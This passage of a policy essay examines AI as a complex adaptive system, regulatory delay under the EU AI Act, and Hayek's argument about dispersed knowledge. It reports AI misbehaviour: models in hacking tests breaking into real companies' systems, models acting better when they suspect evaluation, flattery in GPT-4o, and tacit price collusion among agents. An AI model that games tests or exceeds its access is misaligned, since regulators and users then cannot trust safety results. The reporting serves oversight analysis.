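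Figures on actual cascades come from older software. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and then mostly recovered. US market regulators found that one firm's automated program had begun selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion into an unsettled market. Fast trading programs then traded 27,000 contracts back and forth in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Nobody designed that behaviour, which arose because the programs were reacting to one another.

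The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was larger but had a simpler cause. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike traced the problem to a single file and withdrew it in under an hour and a half. An ordinary rule requiring updates to be released in stages would have limited the damage, so fixed rules can work well against some failures that spread through complex systems.

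The case for tail risks from AI itself rests on scenarios. Kolt and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a wastewater plant and releases untreated sewage, or a failure in the water supply that cools the data centres on which other systems depend. Both are plausible, and a short record without such events is weak evidence of how likely they are. But of the five properties, tail risk has the least support from measurement.

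### Four things people call "AI"

The five properties don't all belong to the same object, and how well the premise holds depends on which object a speaker means.

A trained model with fixed weights (parameters) fits Simon's definition of a complex system, because it has billions of interacting parts and nobody can work out its behaviour by inspecting them. It is harder to call it adaptive. Krakauer and colleagues list language models with brains and economies as systems that adapt or learn, but a model does most of that learning in training, before release. Afterwards it can pick up a pattern from examples in a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Like chrysotile, a saved model stays the same, so a regulator can test the same file this year and next, although there are too many possible questions to test them all.

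A model whose weights never change can still be part of a feedback loop, because its output can change the documents it later retrieves. Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and chatbots now write some of those documents. According to *RAG Collapse*, a model's responses collapse when it retrieves documents it wrote itself.

A model that learns in use has a better claim to being a complex adaptive system. Recommendation software is the everyday example, and chatbots come close when companies update them using customers' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. The model had adapted to its users in a way OpenAI didn't want,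 but people at OpenAI had chosen the signal and run the training, and they could reverse the update.

A population of interacting agents can adapt without retraining. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents picked a name without consulting each other, and both scored if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and had no information that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a shared name. They also favoured certain names even when agents tested alone had shown no preference, and a committed minority could later switch the group to a different name. This is close to a textbook case of emergence. In the same year, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected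 that the game is well known and the models may simply have recognised it from their training data, which the experiment can't rule out.

In a more practical example, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024). The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and a regulator who examined one agent by itself would find nothing wrong. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices were above the competitive level.

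Models can also train on each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves, for a range of theoretical settings, that whether a model collapses depends on which models supply training data to which others. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its supplier draws on stable sources, while a model downstream of an unstable one collapses. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) similarly finds that a variety of models resists collapse better than a single one. These results support the premise fairly strongly for groups of agents, although most of the evidence comes from games, simulations and proofs, not from agents at work in the economy.

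The premise is strongest for the whole ecosystem of developers, funders, users, markets and regulators. Howell places the complexity at this level, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) likewise treats AI systems as components of a larger adaptive system that includes the rules themselves. Firms redesign products when a law changes, users find purposes that no developer planned, and investors move money in response to both. This ecosystem seems clearly to be a complex adaptive system, but it would be one even if every model in it were completely predictable, because people and companies do the adapting.

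As with the nuclear reactor and its three levels, showing that the AI ecosystem is a complex adaptive system doesn't show that rules about models will fail. A rule that requires a developer to test a model before release applies to a fixed model, which has the weakest case for being a complex adaptive system.

### If nearly everything is complex

LaForge and colleagues write that most biological, technological and human systems are complex adaptive systems. If so, calling AI one can't explain why fixed rules should suit farming or aviation but not AI. Paz, who supports the premise, concedes that people often use "complexity" as a rhetorical label for anything difficult, large or uncertain.

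The best reply is to treat complexity as a matter of degree. Kolt and colleagues say that their five properties vary substantially between kinds of AI, and that systems in closed settings or with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks. On this view, the label still distinguishes between AI systems. Thousands of purchasing agents that bargain with each other would rank much higher than a program that reads X-rays in one hospital and never updates itself.

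This repair is sensible, but it changes the claim from AI being a complex adaptive system to some uses of AI being more complex and adaptive than others. That supports a narrower conclusion, since fixed rules may work well for the X-ray program. Someone would also have to specify how much interconnection is too much for fixed rules, and Kolt and colleagues leave the practical thresholds for their own approach to future work.

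### Products with makers

AI also differs from an ant colony in that companies build and sell it. LaForge and colleagues themselves observe that a handful of American and Chinese firms dominate its development. Those firms choose the training data, decide when to release a model and can change a hosted service for all its users overnight. Krakauer and colleagues note that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because engineers design or train them to behave in a particular way. They would hardly call a model's ability emergent either if training had in effect programmed it in.

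Supporters of the premise can answer that developers can build a model without understanding it. Howell points out that even a model's creators can't explain why it produced a particular falsehood. Developers train a model to predict text and then find out what else it can do. Nobody at Google or OpenAI wrote the code for three-digit addition, for example. Developers' control is also limited, because a company can't recall the copies of a model once it has published the weights for download. LaForge and colleagues regard the concentration of power as part of the complex system, since the interests of a few large companies conflict with those of governments and the public.

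These answers show that having a maker doesn't make AI predictable, but regulators still benefit from knowing whom to inspect and fine. Similarly, governments set minimum capital requirements for individual banks even though the financial system adapts constantly and occasionally collapses.

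## How slow rulemaking falls behind AI

Rules about AI could arrive too late even if AI only partly fits the definition of a complex adaptive system. When a technology changes faster than the law, legal scholars call the resulting gap the "pacing problem", a phrase Marchant and colleagues used as the subtitle of their 2011 collection. In his chapter, Gary Marchant argues that the gap is widening because computing power and DNA sequencing improved exponentially for decades while legislatures, agencies and courts became slower to react.

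Marchant uses US air pollution law as an example of a law that assumes a static world. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the EPA to keep updating that standard. Once the EPA updated it, enforcing the old duties unchanged would have been absurd. Even a law about a simple substance like ozone can fall behind, because scientists' knowledge of the substance can change even if the substance doesn't.

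American lawyers call the slowing of agencies ossification. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, describes how cost-benefit studies, environmental assessments and reviews by the president's staff add time, and how agency lawyers then rework the draft to survive the lawsuits they expect. Many agencies respond by making fewer rules and issuing informal guidance, which is quicker but less open to public scrutiny.

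In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises it, governments can still intervene in a technology's early stages but don't yet know its effects. By the time they know, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. By Collingridge's reasoning, a government that acts sooner to address the pacing problem also acts with less knowledge.

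### The AI Act's calendar

A rule's cycle time covers five stages. Somebody notices a harm, officials propose a rule, lawmakers adopt it, it starts to apply, and authorities enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is a good case for dating these stages because it is broad and its calendar is public. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. It also sets separate requirements for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

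The noticing stage has no single date. People had noticed some of the harms years before the European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020. The later stages are easier to date, and most of the dates below appear in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Stage | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | – |
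| Parliament approves it | 13 March 2024 | 2 years 11 months |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First eight bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Most other rules apply and enforcement starts | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Rules for listed high-risk uses apply | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
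| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through. Most of the Act applied 5 years and 3 months after the proposal, but making the law took only 3 years and 3 months of that time. The other two years were a transition period that lawmakers chose to give companies and national authorities.

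The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, changed the last two dates. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

The preamble to the amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two reasons for the postponement. Companies still lacked the technical standards they would use to show compliance, and member states were late in setting up the authorities to supervise them. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extension to August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Lawmakers did not cite continuing changes in AI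 as a reason, though these may have made it hard to standardise.

A delay can also permanently reduce what the rules cover. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date, a grace period lets it keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. A later cut-off lets companies bring more systems to market under the old terms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for a different reason. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU delayed the requirements without fixing this.

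### What changed in AI over the same months

AI capabilities can change a great deal in the eight months the Omnibus took. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

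The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a similar change in models' hacking ability. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, which had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and got extra starting access from a setup error. Even so, an official who based a rule on what models could do in April would have had to rewrite it by December.

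High test scores don't immediately lead to widespread use of AI systems, and many rules govern use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most software developers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, but medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely, part of which is spent on regulatory approval. Existing rules therefore already slow the adoption of medical AI, which gives its regulators more time than those dealing with coding tools. According to the report, researchers disagree about how quickly organisations will adapt, and policies made for fast deployment may be premature.

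### A growth example

Some simple arithmetic shows why a few years matter. If an input to AI grows *g*-fold a year and a rule takes *T* years, the input is g^T times as large when the rule arrives. Take the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training computation that Kolt and colleagues report, and the 3.3 years between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force:

4^3.3 ≈ 97 and 5^3.3 ≈ 203

At that rate, training computation would grow roughly 100- to 200-fold while lawmakers work, and about 1,500- to 5,000-fold over the 5.3 years until most of the Act applied.

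These figures depend heavily on the growth rate. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computation used in the largest training runs may be growing at a different rate, but if it also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase only about 20-fold in 3.3 years.

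The growth matters most for rules that contain a number. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If officials set such a threshold to catch only the largest models, ordinary ones will soon cross it. The final text of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, which does not require a new law, so *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) isn't quite right to criticise the Act for fixing this measure without any provision for updating it. A requirement to test models before release goes out of date more slowly. It applies equally well to a model 200 times larger, although the developer may need different tests.

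### How much of the delay is unavoidable

The AI Act was fairly quick by EU standards. The EU's general data protection law took 4 years and 4 months from proposal to entry into force, and 6 years and 4 months to start applying. The AI Act reached both points about a year faster, although its postponed high-risk rules will take longer to start applying than the data protection law did.

*Accountability in AI* (2021) finds that an earlier stage, from widespread discussion of principles to EU proposals for regulation, went about twice as fast for AI as for data protection. It warns that hurried regulation may be ineffective, which is the opposite of the pacing problem, and adds that we may never know whether early regulation helped or hurt. These comparisons measure how fast lawmakers moved, but neither measures how much harm occurred while people were waiting, which is what a regulator would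 most want to know.

In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, Kim (2026) uses a mathematical model to try to estimate the burden that slow rulemaking places on society. The model represents the spread of AI as an S-shaped curve and the spread of rules as a later one, and the area between the curves is the burden. Kim measures time from ChatGPT's release, 610 days before the AI Act entered into force. In the model, starting regulation one year earlier cuts the burden by 64%, while shortening its two-year rollout by one year cuts it by 30%.

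This result is mostly built into the model. The area between two such curves is roughly the time between their midpoints. Starting a year earlier moves the whole second curve by a year, but shortening the rollout by a year moves its midpoint by only six months. Kim says that the percentages illustrate a structure and aren't precise predictions. The model also treats early and late rules as equally good, which the Collingridge dilemma calls into question. The starting date is odd too, since the Commission had proposed the Act well before ChatGPT existed.

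Much of the delay comes from political choices. Lawmakers chose the two-year transition and then voted to extend it for high-risk systems. Similarly, the US Congress left the phrase that had defeated the asbestos ban in place for twenty-five years. Governments can move quickly when they want to. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August.

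The EU also moved quickly on one part of the Omnibus, a ninth ban in the AI Act, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. It covers systems made to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Companies' obligations can therefore change as the state of the art advances, without another amendment.

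The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date. The preamble attributes the ban to developments since the EU adopted the Act in 2024. But DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, caused a public outcry in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the Act. Counting from then, the ban took more than seven years. Lawmakers had known about the problem for years, so the speed of technological change can't explain most of the delay.

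### When faster correction makes things worse

Revising rules more quickly does not necessarily solve the problem of delay, because a regulator who acts quickly on old information can make things worse. The same thing can happen in a shower with a long pipe. The water is cold, so the person turns up the heat, feels no change and turns it up again. Then the water arrives too hot, and they turn it too far the other way.

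Here is a simplified version for regulation. Let *x* be the gap between how strict a rule is and how strict it should be. A regulator corrects in proportion to the gap it sees, but its information is *d* years old:

dx/dt = −k x(t − d)

The constant *k* measures how strongly the regulator corrects per year, and the outcome depends on *k* times *d*. If this product is below about 0.37, the gap closes smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the rule can swing between too strict and too lax, but the swings fade, whereas above 1.57 they grow.

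At the upper limit, a swing neither grows nor fades, as in x = cos(ωt), where ω is how fast it repeats. The left side of the equation is then −ω sin(ωt), and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωd). The two sides first match when ωd = π/2 and ω = k, so kd = π/2, or about 1.57.

If the information is two years old and *k* is 0.5 per year, their product is 1 and the rule eventually settles. Doubling *k* to 1 raises the product to 2, and each swing is larger than the last. Cutting the delay to one year brings the product back to 1, so the rule settles even with the faster correction. A regulator who watched only for deaths from mesothelioma, with a delay of about 30 years, would have to keep *k* below roughly 0.05 per year for the rule to settle.

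The equation is only an illustration. Nobody has measured *k* or *d* for AI regulation, and legislatures don't make smooth, proportional corrections. The right level of strictness also changes as AI does, so correcting slowly has a drawback that the equation leaves out. Still, the equation suggests that a government should get information faster before it tries to revise its rules faster, for example by requiring companies to report incidents promptly.

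*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, proposes measuring how late reports arrive and how long institutions take to respond. The sum of these two delays would be close to *d*. The article calls for pilot projects to test such measures, so there are no results yet.

Frequent changes also reduce legal certainty, which is people's ability to know in advance what the law requires of them. A company that prepared on time for the high-risk rules of August 2026 spent money earlier than it needed to, and may wait longer next time.

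### Relying on general law

Dickinson argues that lawmakers shouldn't try to keep up with technology at all. The general law of contract, property, crime and liability for harm, he says, already covers most of what AI does because it concerns relationships between people rather than particular machines. Statutes written for specific technologies tend to become outdated. For example, when early elevators frightened people, Minnesota passed a law that required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

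Defamation is Dickinson's most persuasive example. ChatGPT wrongly stated that an Australian mayor had been in prison for bribery. American law can already deal with a libel that no human wrote, because liability depends on publication and fault rather than authorship. A Georgia court had earlier allowed a libel claim over a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Similarly, an AI company could be liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if the company knew about the statement and could have corrected it but kept publishing it.

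Accidents are harder for courts to resolve. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause could be the code, the training data or an interaction between several subsystems, and an injured person may be unable to prove which. Dickinson admits that negligence law is hard to apply here, but says courts have options. They can leave the loss to private insurance or hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. They can also presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it, and make the company show otherwise.

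This argument draws on a well-known distinction between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out that rules take more work to write, because somebody has to decide their content in advance, while standards take more work to apply. Dickinson concludes that standards suit fast-changing technology better, since judges can fill in the details as cases arise. He accepts, however, that most drivers prefer a posted limit.

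Some of Dickinson's own evidence suggests that courts can fall behind too. In the 1980s Congress passed a law against computer hacking that punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Dickinson presents it as a narrow law that came to govern far more conduct than its drafters intended. But the phrase was also broad and left the details to judges, who disagreed about it for decades, until the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for private reasons had not broken the law. Dickinson also notes that Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral terms, but that video recorders and streaming still produced disputes nobody had foreseen.

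Liability also usually comes after the harm, and only if the victim can prove the case. American workers had breathed asbestos dust for decades before an insulation worker's 1973 victory opened the way for others. AI can make proof harder. *AI Act*, the European Commission's online overview of the law, argues that existing law is insufficient partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. An applicant rejected by a hiring system may never learn that they have grounds to sue. The general law looks adequate for false statements about a named person, but probably not for small unfairnesses spread over thousands of applicants.

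General law still applies to AI before an AI statute takes effect. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, studied 684 American federal documents on AI, including proposals that never became law. Their source mostly leaves out general laws, and they warn that a gap in these documents doesn't prove that a sector lacks protection.

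Regulators can also act quickly under existing law. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority did this without an AI law, using the EU's general data protection law, which is older than ChatGPT. But that law is also a detailed statute enforced by regulators, the kind of lawmaking that Dickinson distrusts.

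## What regulators cannot know, and the comparison with central planning

Slow rulemaking would matter less if officials knew in advance what the rules should say. Critics of rule-based regulation doubt that officials can know this. Some, such as Adam Thierer, take their reasons from Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist who explained why a central authority cannot run an economy well.

### Hayek's argument

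Hayek was joining a dispute already twenty-five years old. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody trades them, so they have no market price, and a planner can't tell whether a new railway is worth the steel it uses. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error. It would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up.

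In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) shifted the dispute from calculation to knowledge. He granted that dividing up resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the facts. But the facts are spread across millions of people who each hold only a few, and what they hold is incomplete and often contradictory.

Many of these facts are also local. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Hayek thought statistics could not convey this knowledge to a central board, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may decide what someone should do. The facts also keep changing. A factory stays open because one supplier steps in as soon as another fails to deliver, and a board that waited to collect and combine all the reports would issue its orders too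 late.

Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make decisions, but he also needs to learn what matters elsewhere, which he can do through prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers thousands of miles away use less of it without knowing why it became scarce.

People often add that the knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't put it into words. Hayek doesn't use that term in the essay, and the idea owes more to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Whether knowledge is tacit matters for regulation because a law can order a company to hand over facts that nobody has written down yet, but not knowledge that nobody can express.

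Hayek also conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. This concession matters for AI because judging whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus depends on knowledge that is much closer to science than to what the shipper knows about half-empty steamers.

### Planners, prices and local knowledge in AI

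In the comparison with AI regulation, the regulator takes the place of the planner. Local knowledge is what engineers know about their models and what hospitals, banks and schools know about how their staff use them. The hospital's knowledge fits Hayek's description well. A nurse may know that colleagues on the night shift accept an AI's suggestions without reading them, and a ministry is unlikely to learn that from a form.

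The comparison with central planning is harder to make for prices. AI services have prices, from which customers can learn something about the cost of chips and the demand for them. But the price of a chatbot subscription doesn't include the harm to a stranger whom the chatbot falsely accuses of bribery. Liability awards and insurance premiums could put a price on such harms, but only on those that victims can prove or insurers can estimate. Hayek acknowledged in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices don't reflect some harms, such as factory smoke and the effects of deforestation, and said that such cases need some substitute for the price mechanism.

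The comparison also fails because regulators do a different job. A planner has to decide how much tin goes to each factory, but a regulator who sets a limit can leave nearly all such decisions to other people. The official who sets a speed limit doesn't need to know where anyone is driving, and OSHA could cap asbestos fibres in factory air without knowing how each employer would keep the dust down.

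Some regulation does need a planner's knowledge. When the EPA tried to ban asbestos product by product, the court expected it to know whether safe brake linings existed for older cars and what would replace asbestos pipe. Brake makers and pipe makers knew far more about this than the agency. So Hayek's argument applies more strongly to some rules than to others. A rule against releasing a model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon lets the developer choose how to comply, while a rule that prescribed how to train the model would have officials making the engineers' decisions. The EU's list of high-risk uses falls between the two, since lawmakers had to judge in advance which uses in hiring or education were dangerous.

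### What the law can make companies tell

The central planner Hayek described needed knowledge that was spread among millions of people. But a handful of companies hold most of what is known about the most capable AI models, and a government can order them to share it.

The AI Act already does this. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

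The duties have gaps. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a company may not have to report a near miss. Companies also write the documents themselves, and an office with too few specialists could receive thousands of pages and learn little from them.

Still, a legal duty gives a regulator more reliable access than goodwill does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has mostly depended on companies letting it test their models. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. AISI did test the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, before release, but when testing is voluntary, a company can decide each time how much the government learns.

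Regulators cannot learn from developers' disclosures how a night-shift nurse uses AI. Knowledge of how people use AI is scattered, and a regulator concerned with bad decisions in hospitals would have to ask hospitals. That part of Hayek's argument holds, but it applies equally to medicines and X-ray machines, which governments regulate anyway.

### What the developers don't know either

Hayek argued that central planners can't collect the knowledge they need from the people who have it, but with AI, sometimes nobody has it. A disclosure law can't make a company reveal a fact it hasn't discovered, and leaving the decision to the company doesn't help either, because the company doesn't know the fact.

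Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an unusually detailed example. An outside partner had built hacking tests in which Claude models were told they had no internet access. A setup error gave them access, and they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a batch of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Evidence of the fourth incident had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months, but even the strictest reporting deadline would not have required a report of it until August if the deadline ran from the moment of discovery.

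Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

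Proponents of Hayek's view can reply that markets also discover things nobody knew, a point he made in later work. Companies try different products, customers choose, and everyone learns what works. That is a good way to find out which coding assistant people prefer, but a worse one to find out whether a model will break into a stranger's network, because the stranger never agreed to the experiment. A regulator can instead require companies to test for this before release.

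Another problem with testing is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In one AISI test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

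A model can register that it may be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring the effect on behaviour by having an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states review transcripts of its behavioural tests. The investigator linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction.

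One small study has measured the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

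Some arithmetic shows what such an effect could do to a safety test. Let *p* be the rate of bad behaviour when the model suspects nothing, *q* the rate when it suspects a test, and *s* the share of test runs in which it is suspicious. The tester then sees:

observed rate = s·q + (1 − s)·p

With *p* at 34%, *q* at 7% and *s* at 96%, the tester sees a rate of about 8%, while users who arouse no suspicion would see 34%. The example shows only how large the gap could be, because the numbers come from different tests and considering the possibility of a test is a weaker condition than being told about one. Adding more test runs of the same kind wouldn't close the gap.

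This weakens an earlier point in favour of fixed rules. A regulator can retest a saved model that hasn't changed, but the results may not describe what the model does in use, because a model, unlike an asbestos fibre, may behave better when it is being tested.

Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only until it ended. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its rules. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use, but that is also getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. AISI had warned of this in May 2026, and by December some of the changes had come faster than it expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*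 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

### How well people have forecast AI

A regulator who can't observe everything about today's models might still plan sensibly with a good forecast of future models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

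Some forecasts were far off. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September of that year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

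This is good evidence that officials shouldn't build a law around one expected path for AI, but weaker evidence that the path is unknowable. Most of the errors underestimated progress, which a regulator could partly correct by assuming faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in another survey were mostly close. Its respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their one bad miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, which is a major concern for regulators. Their forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

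Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So people underestimated what AI could do but were about right about its short-term effect on the economy. Regulators need to know about AI's effects at least as much as its test scores, and 18 months is too short to tell whether forecasts of those effects will stay accurate.

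The company leaders' success is hard to interpret. They may have known things that outsiders didn't, which would strengthen the case for disclosure. Or they may predict rapid progress whatever happens, partly because investors like to hear it, and this time they were nearly right.

### Whether AI could supply what planners lacked

Lange suggested in the 1960s that a computer could solve a planner's equations in under a second, and AI has revived the idea. If AI could gather and process the information that Hayek said planners could not, it might also do so for regulators.

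The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, thinks AI can't rescue central planning. Hayek was concerned as much with adapting to change and creating new information as with processing existing information, and some of the knowledge he described never enters the data a model could learn from. Acemoglu adds that planners did not always fail for lack of knowledge. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible from people who were starving.

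Acemoglu then uses Hayek's argument against the AI industry. Hayek wanted many people to use their own knowledge, but a few large companies lead AI development, and much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. Acemoglu named Google and Microsoft as the leaders, and there are more serious competitors now, though still only a handful. If decentralisation is the goal, Acemoglu argues, governments may need regulation to achieve it. One can therefore accept everything Hayek wrote about knowledge and still want more rules for AI companies.

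Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) that the socialist calculation debate and the modern debate over AI are in important respects the same. He focuses on prediction, and says AI could not have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to missing data rather than randomness, because such outcomes depend on an enormous number of factors and on how people influence one another. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, describes one of his main examples, in which 160 research teams used machine learning and years of unusually rich data to predict how the lives of particular families would turn out. By Sunstein's account, the models did only slightly better than chance.

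Sunstein's limit applies to critics and companies as well as regulators. If nobody can predict how a complex system will respond, critics can't be confident that a particular rule will fail, nor can companies be confident that a particular product will be safe. Sunstein allows that AI might still give a reliable range of probabilities in such a system. Hayek similarly thought, in his 1964 essay on complex phenomena, that science could often predict the general pattern of events but not the details. Many rules require only a prediction of the general pattern. For example, a city can expect a lower speed limit to reduce deaths without knowing which deaths it will prevent.

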